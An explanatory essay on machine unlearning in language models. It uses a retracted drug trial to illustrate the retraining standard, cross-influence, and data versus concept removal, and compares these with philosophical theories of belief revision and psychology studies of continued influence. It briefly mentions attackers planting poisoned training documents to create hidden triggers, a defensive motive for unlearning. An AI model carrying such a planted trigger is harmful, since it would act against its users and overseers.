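# Unlearning and the retraction of dependent conclusions in trained language models

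## What does withdrawing training data ask of a language model?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to undo the effects of particular training data on a trained model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who wanted systems that could forget data along with its "lineages", meaning whatever the system had derived from it.

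After training data is withdrawn, a language model may still retain a document's wording, the facts it stated, and the conclusions that rested on those facts. The conclusions are difficult to handle because the document may not contain them. People also have trouble retracting such conclusions, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman attributed to the burden of remembering what each belief rests on. Whether trained models have a similar burden depends first on what counts as removal.

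### From documents to weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training usually starts from random weights. The training program takes a batch of passages, has the model predict each next token, and measures how little probability the model gave to the token that really followed. It then works out, for every weight, which direction would make that error smaller, and moves the weight a short way:

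new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on this batch

The program repeats this over a corpus that may contain trillions of tokens. The only trace a document leaves in the model is its share of these small shifts.

No part of a trained model is labeled with its source, for two reasons. First, each batch mixes many passages and changes most of the weights, and nearly every other batch changes those same weights too. Second, the changes depend on one another, because the gradient at each step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. Removing one document near the start of training would slightly alter every later change. An engineer who had logged the exact change a document caused could therefore subtract it and still not get the model that training without the document would have produced.

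Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast models with databases, where deleting an entry is routine. There is no clean way to find a single training example in a model, let alone remove it. A report on erasure in AI systems from the European Union's board of data protection authorities (EDPB, 2025) likens models to "lossy compressors" of their training data. Deleting the original file may keep a person's data out of future models, as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) observe in *Descent-to-Delete*, but it does not change the data's influence on existing ones.

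For the purposes of unlearning, a model "knows" or "concludes" something if it gives that statement a high probability when a prompt calls for it, whether the statement appeared in a thousand training documents or in none.

### Reasons for withdrawal

The oldest motive for withdrawing training data is legal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people demand erasure of their personal data when the holder no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that they have since withdrawn (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*, a note by the law firm Matheson, ranks this right among the most frequently exercised in the GDPR. It counts 32 authorities in a joint review of compliance, in which the EDPB (2026) identified seven recurring issues. It is unsettled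 whether Article 17 applies to a model as well as to the files it was trained on, though Bogen and colleagues remark that machine-learning researchers often assume it does. Copyright is another motive, and the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Data may also turn out to be wrong. A journal may retract a paper whose finding a model has already absorbed, or an attacker may have planted poisoned documents. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that such an attacker wants an indirect effect, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, so a model that merely stops reciting the poisoned text is no safer.

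### Two trials of one drug

Suppose a corpus contains reports of two clinical trials of the same new drug. Trial A measured blood pressure and drowsiness. Trial B, which other investigators ran on other patients, measured blood pressure only. A model that trains on both comes to affirm three statements:

- The drug lowers blood pressure. Either trial is enough to support this.
- The drug causes no drowsiness. This rests on trial A alone.
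- Drivers may take the drug. No document contains this sentence. The model arrives at it from the other two.

Now the journal retracts trial A because its investigators made up patients. The model should keep the claim about blood pressure, since trial B gives it alternative support, meaning other data that would justify the same conclusion. The model should drop the claims about drowsiness and drivers. The claim about drivers is a dependent conclusion, which is something the model came to hold because of certain data, even if those data don't state it. Trial B does not support this claim, because a drug can lower blood pressure and still make people fall asleep while driving.

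After the retraction, the model should be in the same position as a reader who knows only trial B and some general pharmacology, and who can do little more than guess from similar drugs. The retraction is not evidence that the drug causes drowsiness, so the model should not adopt the opposite conclusion.

The withdrawn report has connections in two directions. The downstream ones lead to whatever the model concluded from it, such as the advice to drivers. Downstream effects can include general skills as well as single facts. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that trains on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If it then fails on the questions in that dataset but still solves other kinds of hard problems better than it would have without that training, it has kept a general skill it gained from the solutions.

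The remaining data may also contain upstream facts from which a removed fact can be deduced. If trial B had also timed its patients' reactions and found no slowing, and a textbook in the corpus explained that sedating drugs slow reactions, the model could reach "no drowsiness" without trial A. Bogen and colleagues give an everyday example of such latent information. A model can combine a sentence stating that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday with another stating that Susan lives in Philadelphia, and infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. The inference might be wrong, since he might attend by video. Anyone who deleted an explicit statement of his whereabouts would also have to consider these two sentences.

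Whether an upstream route counts as a failure depends on why the data was withdrawn. If the data came from a retracted trial, the route is harmless and even welcome, because it amounts to independent evidence. The route is a serious problem when the data was secret. If Carlos wanted his movements kept private, he would hardly care that the model had worked them out rather than read them. In either case, a downstream conclusion with no other support cannot be defended as independent evidence.

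### The retraining standard

The forget set is the training examples to be withdrawn, and the retain set is the rest. In the example, the forget set is the report of trial A, and the retain set is everything else in the corpus, including trial B. The usual test of success, here called the retraining standard, is whether the unlearned model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch by the same procedure on the retain set alone. Such retraining is generally infeasible for large language models, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, so the retrained model serves mostly as a reference point.

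Making "indistinguishable" precise takes some care, because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the batches differ from run to run, and the same corpus yields a slightly different model each time. The comparison therefore has to be between two distributions of models. Neel and colleagues borrowed a measure of closeness from differential privacy, a body of methods for limiting how much any one record can affect a published result. In the form that Triantafillou and colleagues give, an algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S within it and every set R of possible outcomes, both of these hold:

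P[Train(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[Unlearn(Train(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

P[Unlearn(Train(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[Train(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

D∖S is the retain set, D with S removed. Train(D∖S) is the model produced by retraining on the retain set. Unlearn(Train(D), S, D) is the model produced by applying the unlearning algorithm, which can use both S and D, to the original model. P is a probability over the randomness of the two procedures. R can be any collection of weight settings, such as all those under which the model generates denials that the drug causes drowsiness. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference.

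Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and 20% of retrained models would deny the drowsiness. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first inequality requires at least 17.2% of unlearned models to deny it too, and the second allows at most 23.1%. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical, which is the exact form of the standard.

The definition describes a procedure, so inspecting a single set of weights cannot show whether it holds. It also leaves open what should be compared. Neel and colleagues distinguish algorithms whose whole saved state must pass the test from those for which only the published model must, and Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured between behaviours. The guarantees that Neel and colleagues proved cover convex models, in which every local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum, but language models are not convex.

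The standard also requires the unlearned model to keep whatever the retain set still supports. If a model retrained without trial A still learns from trial B that the drug lowers blood pressure, the unlearned model must state this too, and an algorithm that erased the claim would fail by removing too much. Triantafillou and colleagues argue more generally that unlearning has to remove the additional knowledge gained from training on the forget set, so a successfully unlearned model may still answer questions about that set correctly.

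CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues attribute this to holiday photographs like those people take at Disney World. Alternative support can even be older than the material to be removed. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) looked for matching runs of seven words and found about a fifth of the lyrics of The Weeknd's song *Red Terror* in a corpus that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

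Ren and colleagues define unlearning as getting as close as possible to the retrained model, and infer that the unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set. This inference holds only where the retain set contains no information about what is in the forget set.

Meeting the standard will not satisfy everyone. A retrained model that has lost its evidence about drowsiness may invent an answer, and a person who asked for secrecy may find that the model still reveals the secret because it learned it from another source. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that the standard concerns the influence of a particular dataset, and that truthfulness and secrecy are separate aims that need their own tests. That seems right for the retracted trial, where the complaint is about the evidence, not the topic.

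A more troublesome problem is how much depends on choosing the forget set correctly. Requests seldom include a list of documents. Jha and colleagues traced the words of *Never Gonna Give You Up* to at least 147 documents in one corpus, and their examples of unexpected sources include a Python file and a restaurant review. In the drug example, suppose the writer of a patient leaflet relied on trial A to advise that drivers may take the drug. If the leaflet stays in the retain set, a retrained model will learn the advice from it. The advice will then count as supported, because the standard depends only on which texts remain, not on whether those texts have lost their own evidence.

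The standard also treats a model as the product of a set of data, but developers train language models in stages, and the order matters. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set. For a simplified linear model, they proved that two copies trained on the same data in opposite orders diverge exponentially during such unlearning, so they cannot both stay close to one retrained reference. They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders. After identical unlearning, the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20% between orders. This counts against methods that ignore a model's history more than against the standard itself, because fixing the order of the stages as part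 of "Train" makes the reference well defined again. However, an algorithm without information about the order cannot reliably reach that reference.

### How much a statement owes to a source

The retraining standard compares whole models. To ask about one statement, one can use the same comparison on a smaller scale. The memorization score of a training example, due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, is the probability that a model gets the example right after training on everything, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on everything else:

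mem(i) = P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f from Train(D) − P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f from Train(D∖{xᵢ})

Here f is the trained model, xᵢ is the input of example i, and yᵢ is its correct continuation or label. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high because a model would call that cat a chair only if it had been trained on that picture with that label.

Cross-influence keeps the subtraction and changes the question. It measures what including example i does to the answer on some other example j:

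xinf(i, j) = P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f from Train(D) − P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f from Train(D∖{xᵢ})

Triantafillou and colleagues take the notion from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025), where memorization is the special case in which i and j are the same example. In their version j is also in the training data, but the subtraction doesn't require this, and *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the same idea to texts outside the training set. So let i be the report of trial A, and let j be a question about the drug with the answer in the table. All the probabilities are invented.

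| Statement the model affirms | Trained on A and B | Trained without A | Cross-influence of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| The drug causes no drowsiness | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Drivers may take the drug | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Unlearning aims to match the probabilities in the third column. An unlearned model that affirmed "no drowsiness" with probability 0.01 would fall below the target, which would suggest that somebody had tampered with that answer. The case to watch for is a model that drops to 0.40 on drowsiness but stays at 0.84 on drivers, because it has unlearned the fact but kept the conclusion that depended on it.

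A source can be strong evidence and still have a low cross-influence, because another source may support the same conclusion. Suppose that removing trial B alone would lower the blood-pressure figure from 0.96 to 0.94, and removing both trials would lower it to 0.50. Individually, the trials have influences of 0.03 and 0.02, but together they account for 0.46. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small language model, where near-duplicates of a text sharply reduce its influence on itself, although the model can still reproduce the text almost word for word.

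*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* found that each training example had close to zero influence on a model's predictions for a typical news article outside the training data, since models mostly learn patterns that many documents share. The exceptions were examples with rare information. A lone trial of a new drug is a plausible exception, unlike the thousandth article on the benefits of exercise.

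Such measurements take a lot of compute, because each probability is an average over many training runs. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorization, shows that two models are enough for an unbiased estimate if a random split decides which of them is trained on the example, but the estimate from a single pair is noisy.

### Data removal and concept removal

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks. Data removal undoes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, as the retraining standard describes. Concept removal treats the forget set as a sample of something larger, such as a topic, an artistic style or a dangerous skill, and aims for a model trained without any instance of it. If S_full is all the training examples of the concept, the reference model is Train(D∖S_full) instead of Train(D∖S). Triantafillou and colleagues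 call data removal "untraining" and would keep "unlearning" for concept removal. Yoon and colleagues would keep "machine unlearning" for data removal, so readers can't tell from the word alone which task a paper addresses.

The effect of removing training data depends on what the removed examples, called the forget set, influenced. If they affected neither the model's answers about those examples nor its other answers, the model should stay as it is. If they affected only the answers about those examples, the model loses only that information, which might be the exact number of patients in trial A. If they also affected other answers, those change too, as with the claims about drowsiness and drivers.

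Concept removal can require a quite different change from data removal, even with the same forget set. Suppose the request is to remove the drug altogether, with the report of trial A as the sample. S_full now includes trial B. With the invented figures, the right probability for "lowers blood pressure" is 0.93 under data removal and about 0.50 under concept removal, and no algorithm can produce both. The difference is largest when the model has memorized none of the forget set, because data removal then requires no change while concept removal may require a drastic one.

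Experiments with corrupted training data support this. Goel and colleagues (2024), whose work Triantafillou and colleagues reinterpret in these terms, found that data-removal algorithms failed badly when the forget set contained only the corrupted data that had been discovered. The rest stayed in the retain set and continued to affect the model. Tests can mislead in the same way. A membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether it trained on a given example, may find no trace of the forget set even though the model still has the whole concept from other examples.

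Requests to remove a concept are easily confused with requests to remove data because developers usually handle both in the same way. Qiu and colleagues explain that when a request concerns a person or a book, developers usually collect texts about it and give these to the algorithm as the forget set. The algorithm therefore receives a request about a concept in the same form as a request about data. Concept removal also requires a clearly bounded concept. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because no natural subset of the training data corresponds to them.

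Withdrawing a retracted trial is a case of data removal, which covers the forget set's influence on any of the model's answers. No document in the forget set states the advice to drivers, but removing it is still data removal rather than concept removal, because a model retrained on the same data without trial A would not give that advice with any confidence.

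## Why do people keep conclusions whose support has been withdrawn?

Suppose a physician read the report of trial A last year and has since told patients that they may drive while taking the drug. When the journal retracts the report, the physician should stop giving that advice, but first has to realise that it came from the report. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people mostly can't trace their beliefs back to their sources, and that they would be unwise to try.

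### Karen's aptitude test

In Harman's example, a student called Karen takes an aptitude test. Her results show an aptitude for science and music but little for history or philosophy. This matches only some of her grades, since she had done well in history and badly in music. Karen trusts the results and concludes that her history course was easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. She decides to take more music and no more history. Some days later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else, and that the testers have lost her own.

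On a foundations theory of belief, a person should hold a belief only while they have a satisfactory reason for it. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1992) explains that a person may keep a belief that has lost one justification if an independent one remains, but must give it up when none are left. Karen's new opinions about her talents, her history course and her efforts in music all came from the report, so she should drop them all and go back to what her grades suggest.

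On a coherence theory, a person may keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, wherever it came from, and should change no more than necessary. According to the philosopher Richard Feldman's review of the book (1989), Harman measures the size of a change by counting the explicit beliefs added and dropped, and takes beliefs to cohere mainly when some of them explain others. Karen has to give up the belief that the scores were hers. Her other new opinions still cohere, because a low aptitude for history and an easy course would together explain her good grade. Keeping them is therefore a smaller change, by Harman's count, than dropping them.

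This looks like the wrong answer for Karen, who surely ought to reconsider. Harman can agree, because his version of the coherence theory includes a rule he calls positive undermining, under which people should stop believing something when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. If Karen remembers that the report convinced her of her musical talent, she has to abandon that belief. Harman rejects negative undermining, under which people should stop believing anything that they do not associate with an adequate justification. The two rules differ if Karen has forgotten why she thinks she is musical. She should then give up the belief under negative undermining even if nobody ever discredits the report, but under positive undermining she may keep it even after the report turns out to be someone else's.

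Harman's argument against negative undermining runs as follows:

1. Under a foundations theory, people have to give up every belief for which they no longer have a justification.
2. To comply, they would have to remember their justifications, including all the intermediate steps.
3. People rarely remember these things. They also shouldn't try, because memory and retrieval are limited and they need the room for more important matters.
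4. A foundations theory therefore implies that people should abandon most of what they believe, which is implausible.
5. So a person may keep a belief until there is a positive reason to think that its grounds were bad.

The third step is known as the clutter argument. Harman writes that a conscientious believer would have to store "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises" (quoted in Millgram, 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*). He also treats clutter avoidance as a general principle, which explains why nobody has to believe every trivial consequence of what they already believe. His companion principle, "get back", is that people should not give up a belief they could immediately and rationally reinstate.

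Feldman objects that the argument overlooks a third possibility, that people often acquire a new justification after losing the original one. For example, he no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him. This knowledge gave him a current reason for the belief, and retaining it takes almost no memory. A foundations theorist who allows such reasons can deny that most beliefs must be given up.

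Feldman also thinks that Harman's own rule is too lenient. Someone might believe that it will be sunny for next Sunday's family picnic, with no forecast and no record of being right about such things. Nothing has positively undermined the belief, yet it seems unjustified. This objection is persuasive, and it leaves the clutter argument to work only against the demand that people remember their original evidence. That demand is the one that matters when somebody withdraws a source, because people can't tell from a general trust in their memory which beliefs depended on a particular report.

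### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Harman found it hard to say whether his theory was about how people do reason or how they should, because he thought the two were closely related. Experiments in which people learn that their evidence was worthless are therefore relevant to his theory.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports the classic experiments on this question, one with 60 female high school students and another with 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a measure of social sensitivity. The experimenters assigned them at random to hear that they had done better than the average student, worse, or about the same (Greenspan and Loftus, 2022). Afterwards the experimenters explained that they had fixed the results in advance and at random. Participants understood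 this, but their ratings of their own ability still leaned towards the false feedback. In the experiment with undergraduates, observers who watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing also held on to their first impressions of the participants.

A fuller debriefing, which also covered how impressions can outlast their evidence, worked better, and participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves. Harman could explain this by positive undermining. The ordinary debriefing discredited the feedback, while the fuller one made participants see that their current opinion of themselves depended on that feedback.

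Warning participants before the feedback, instead of debriefing them afterward, would help separate the possible explanations. If they knew from the start that a score was meaningless and it still affected how they judged themselves, forgetting the justification could not be the cause, because they would never have had one.

### The warehouse fire

Other experiments study how people respond when a later report corrects earlier news. In the best-known one, from 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave students a series of short messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet's wiring. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet, and later read a correction saying the closet had been empty. A control group read that the closet was empty but never read about the materials. Both groups remembered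 the story about equally well, but the group that had read the false report was more likely to mention the flammable materials when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The difference was large (d = 1.521), with the group averages about one and a half standard deviations apart.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment in French with 44 people. The sixth of the fifteen messages mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the thirteenth retracted this. Participants then answered six questions, such as where the explosions had probably taken place, by dividing ten points among four possible answers. The 21 who had read the false message gave more points to answers that fitted it than the 23 controls did.

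An earlier online version by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) found no difference between the groups. But its control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty, so these participants also had the idea in mind. Connor Desai and Reimers took both groups' references to paint and gas as a sign of continued influence. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction may have worked, since people can think of flammable materials without prompting.

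Across the wider literature the effect is much smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, false information still had a slight influence after it was corrected (r = –.05, p = .045). That correlation accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers and corresponds to a d of about 0.1. Some experiments find no effect. *Did he or didn't he?* describes three experiments in which a single damaging claim strongly affected what participants thought of a person. After the claim was retracted, one experiment found a small continued influence and the other two found none.

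Another meta-analysis seems to point the opposite way. Chan and Albarracín combined 245 effects from 75 studies on misinformation about science and concluded that attempts to correct it were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11, 95% confidence interval –0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Chan and Albarracín's figure measures how far corrections moved people, whereas Walter and Tukachinsky measured how much influence was left over, so the two averages can't be compared directly. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined several kinds of study, including work on belief updating, belief perseverance and continued influence. An average over such different designs does little to explain why a particular conclusion survives. The safest reading of all this work is that people often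 retract most of what a discredited source led them to think, and that how much they keep varies a great deal with the setting.

### Forgotten reasons or new ones?

Harman's use of these experiments depends on why the beliefs persist. If participants keep a belief because they have forgotten what it rested on, they are not keeping track of their reasons as a foundations theory requires, which is what Harman claims. If they keep it because they have thought of other reasons for it, they have a justification in mind, though perhaps a poor one. A foundations theorist can accept that and criticise only the new reasons.

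Psychologists once explained continued influence in a way that fits Harman's view. They proposed that people draw inferences from a report before anyone discredits it, and afterwards cannot find and change them all. Johnson and Seifert call this the "editing problem" in *Memory and Discredited Information*. If so, an early correction should work better than a late one, because there would be fewer inferences to change. Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested this with the warehouse story, and participants who read the correction immediately relied on the false report as much as those who read it later.

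It did matter whether the false information explained something. In another experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants used discredited information when it supplied a cause for the events, but not when the story mentioned the same content only in passing. Giving participants a different cause also reduced the influence of the discredited one. This resembles what happened to Karen. Without the paint and the gas cylinders, the explosions have no explanation, and people seem reluctant to leave a gap in the story.

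The experiments on self-assessment also suggest that whether people keep a conclusion depends partly on the reasons they can think of afterwards. In the experiments that *Belief Perseverance* describes, participants listed either few or many reasons why a reported outcome, or an alternative to it, might have come about. Those who listed many reasons for the reported outcome no longer believed in it after the debriefing, while those who listed many reasons for the alternative believed in the reported outcome more firmly. Forgetting the original evidence would not produce this pattern, but it makes sense if people judge an outcome by how easily reasons for it come to mind, rather than by how many they list, because thinking of many is hard.

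Forgetting the correction doesn't seem to be the main problem either. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that discredited information can keep influencing people who remember the retraction well. In that study, a detailed warning about the effect reduced people's reliance on outdated information but didn't end it.

Some evidence does fit Harman's account. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when time had passed between the false information and the correction, as one would expect if dependent beliefs get harder to trace. Laboratory studies are also poorly suited to testing whether people forget their justifications, because participants usually learn within the same session that a report was false, when they can hardly have forgotten where they got the idea. A better test would discredit a source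 months later and then remind half of the participants which of their opinions came from it. If the reminder made them drop those opinions, they had probably kept them because they had forgotten the source.

The experiments so far give Harman's explanation only weak support. The clutter argument does not depend on them, because it requires only the everyday observation that people seldom remember how they came to believe most things.

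### Contraction without stored reasons

If people do not store their reasons, something else must determine which other beliefs they give up when they withdraw one. The most influential formal answer is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. This is an idealisation, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

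The theory has an operation for each kind of change. Expansion adds a sentence to K, along with whatever follows from the two together. Revision adds a sentence and removes anything that contradicts it. Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes the sentence p and adds nothing. Contraction is the right operation for a withdrawn claim, because the person should stop believing the claim without coming to believe its opposite.

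Deleting a belief p alone is rarely enough, because other beliefs may still imply it. The guiding idea is to remove as little as possible, but this rarely determines which beliefs to remove. In the simplest case, which Doyle gives, someone believes both α and β and has to stop believing their conjunction. Giving up either one would be enough, and neither loss is smaller. Gärdenfors therefore added a ranking of sentences by "epistemic entrenchment", which reflects how reluctant the person is to give each one up. The person gives up α if it ranks below β, and gives up both if they rank equally.

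Let n be "the drug causes no drowsiness" and v be "drivers may take the drug". The physician believes n and n → v (if the drug causes no drowsiness, then drivers may take it), so K also contains v. The physician must now contract K by n. There are two ways to remove n while losing as little as possible. If the physician ranks them equally and keeps only what they have in common, there is a third outcome.

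| What remains of K | In words | Does the advice to drivers survive? |
|---|---|---|
| v and its consequences | Drivers may take the drug | Yes |
| n ↔ v and its consequences | The drug causes no drowsiness if and only if drivers may take it | No |
| n → v and its consequences | If the drug causes no drowsiness, drivers may take it | No |

All three outcomes satisfy the AGM postulates, the formal conditions that the theory places on a rational contraction. Entrenchment decides among them. When p is not a logical truth, a belief q in K survives the removal of p exactly when

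p < p ∨ q

where < means "is less entrenched than" and ∨ means "or". For the advice to drivers, the condition is n < n ∨ v. Suppose the physician ranks n at 1. If the sentence "the drug causes no drowsiness or drivers may take it" ranks at 2, the advice stays. If that sentence also ranks at 1, the advice goes. The condition does not mention that the physician had inferred v from n. A conclusion can therefore outlast its only support without breaking any of the theory's rules, provided that it ranks high enough.

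Some versions of the theory do keep a little of this history by using a belief base, a smaller set of sentences from which the rest follow. If the base is {n, n → v}, removing n leaves n → v, and the advice disappears because nothing now implies it. If the base is {n, v}, removing n leaves v in place. Both bases have the same consequences, so the original AGM theory does not distinguish between them.

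Belief bases also behave differently when the person accepts a withdrawn claim again. In the AGM theory, removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief, a property called recovery. Recovery does not hold for belief bases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. If the physician's base were the single sentence "n and v", removing n would leave nothing, and accepting n again would not bring back v.

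### Does revision have to consult arguments?

The philosopher John Pollock thought no theory of this kind could succeed. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, he and Gillies argue that a set of beliefs and the logical relations among them contain too little information to determine how the beliefs should change. A theory also has to consider the arguments that led a person to those beliefs.

Their case depends on a distinction between two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that red lights are shining on it undercuts this reason, but doesn't suggest that the object is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too.

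The retraction of trial A is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the evidence about drowsiness without showing that the drug makes people sleepy. AGM revision handles this case poorly. When new information is logically consistent with K, the theory adds it and removes nothing, and "The investigators made up patients" contradicts neither n nor v. Under the AGM rules, a physician who had never formed an opinion about the trial's honesty would accept the news and still believe that drivers may take the drug. Someone would have to decide separately to contract by n, and the postulates don't specify when to do that.

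On Pollock's theory, a belief is justified if at least one undefeated argument supports it, and it is as strong as the strongest such argument. The retraction defeats every argument that depends on trial A, so only the claim about blood pressure remains justified, because trial B still supports it. But the physician can apply this theory only if they have kept those arguments, and Harman denies that people can do this.

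*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors 1992, first published in 1990) defends coherence theories. By Doyle's account, Gärdenfors objects to foundations theories on three grounds: storing and processing reasons takes too many resources, people do not in fact reason that way, and the reasons are superfluous because one can sometimes reconstruct them from the entrenchment ranking. Yet Gärdenfors himself appeals to reasons when he explains when contraction is appropriate. His example is a malfunctioning measuring instrument, which shows that the reasons for some beliefs were invalid.

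Doyle replies that the two approaches differ less than their supporters think. Foundations theories can be just as conservative, and he designed his own program for recording reasons, an early truth maintenance system, to change as few beliefs as it could. He also doubts that the ranking saves any work. If it contains enough information to recover the reasons, updating it takes at least as much work as updating the reasons would. This seems a good answer to the complaint about the work involved. A ranking that takes less work to update is possible, but it would not record which conclusions depended on the withdrawn claim.

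*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two kinds of theory are mathematically equivalent. This doesn't settle the dispute about people, because someone with a limited memory may find one of two equivalent methods much harder to carry out. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that the usual coherence interpretation of AGM is untenable because it ignores the difference between derived and non-derived beliefs. The physician's two belief bases differ in this respect. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, observe that the theory also offers little guidance on how to obtain a ranking from users, data or experts. They add that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

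Harman also rejected the idea of avoiding the dispute by using degrees of belief, with the physician simply becoming less confident in the advice. His objection was again the labour involved. Under the updating method he considered, a person with n beliefs needs about 2ⁿ additions to work out how new evidence affects one proposition, so thirty beliefs would require about a billion. Millgram replies that most beliefs bear on one another only indirectly. For example, his beliefs about his corner grocery affect his beliefs about East Asian politics only through his belief that the newspaper he buys there is genuine. A network that records these local connections can make updating manageable, but it has to store which beliefs depend on which.

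Millgram's broader criticism concerns what Harman means by "too hard". A task can be hard in practice, because a person lacks the memory or time for it, or hard in principle, so that even an enormous computer would not help. Remembering one's reasons is hard only in practice, but judging the coherence of a whole system of beliefs may well be hard in principle. If it involves adding up the support that beliefs give each other along every possible path, it includes the network reliability problem, for which no efficient general method is known. Millgram admits that this is partly guesswork, because Harman never defined coherence exactly, but the point about reasons does not depend on it. Millgram notes that it is easy to write a program that, when a belief is deleted, follows pointers to everything that belief supported and deletes whatever has no independent support. The clutter argument therefore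 applies only to believers with a memory like ours, and gives no general reason to prefer a coherence theory.

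## Can a model be retrained without the data at an acceptable cost?

Millgram's program for retracting beliefs has to store a pointer from each belief to everything it supports. Retraining from scratch needs no such pointers, because the new model starts from random weights and forms every conclusion from the documents that remain. If a developer retrains without the report of trial A, the new model still learns about blood pressure from trial B but has no basis for the advice to drivers. The developer doesn't have to know which conclusions depended on the report, or even that the old model had drawn any, but does have to repeat the training on every other document to remove this one.

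Retraining does not remove a conclusion that some retained document repeats, but its more obvious drawback is the cost.

### The price of starting again

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. The run took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 36,900 processor-hours. It would cost about $92,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per processor-hour.

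Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses for each token times the number of tokens. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 286 times as much computation. At the same price and efficiency, that comes to 10.5 million processor-hours and $26 million, or about six weeks on 10,000 processors. This rough estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and the later stages of training. The developer would have to repeat those stages too, because they start from the weights that the first stage produced.

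A large company could afford to retrain a model once, but not for every erasure request. It could instead collect requests and leave all the withdrawn data out of the next model it already planned to train. Until then, people would keep using the old model and getting the answer that drivers may take the drug.

### Retraining one shard at a time

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to retrain only part of a system. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

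1. Split the training data at random into S equal parts, called shards, so that each example is in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no gradients or weights.
3. Within each shard, add the data in R slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then train on the first two slices together and save again, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
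4. To answer a query, run all S models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete an example, go back to the last weights saved before its slice and repeat the training from there without it.

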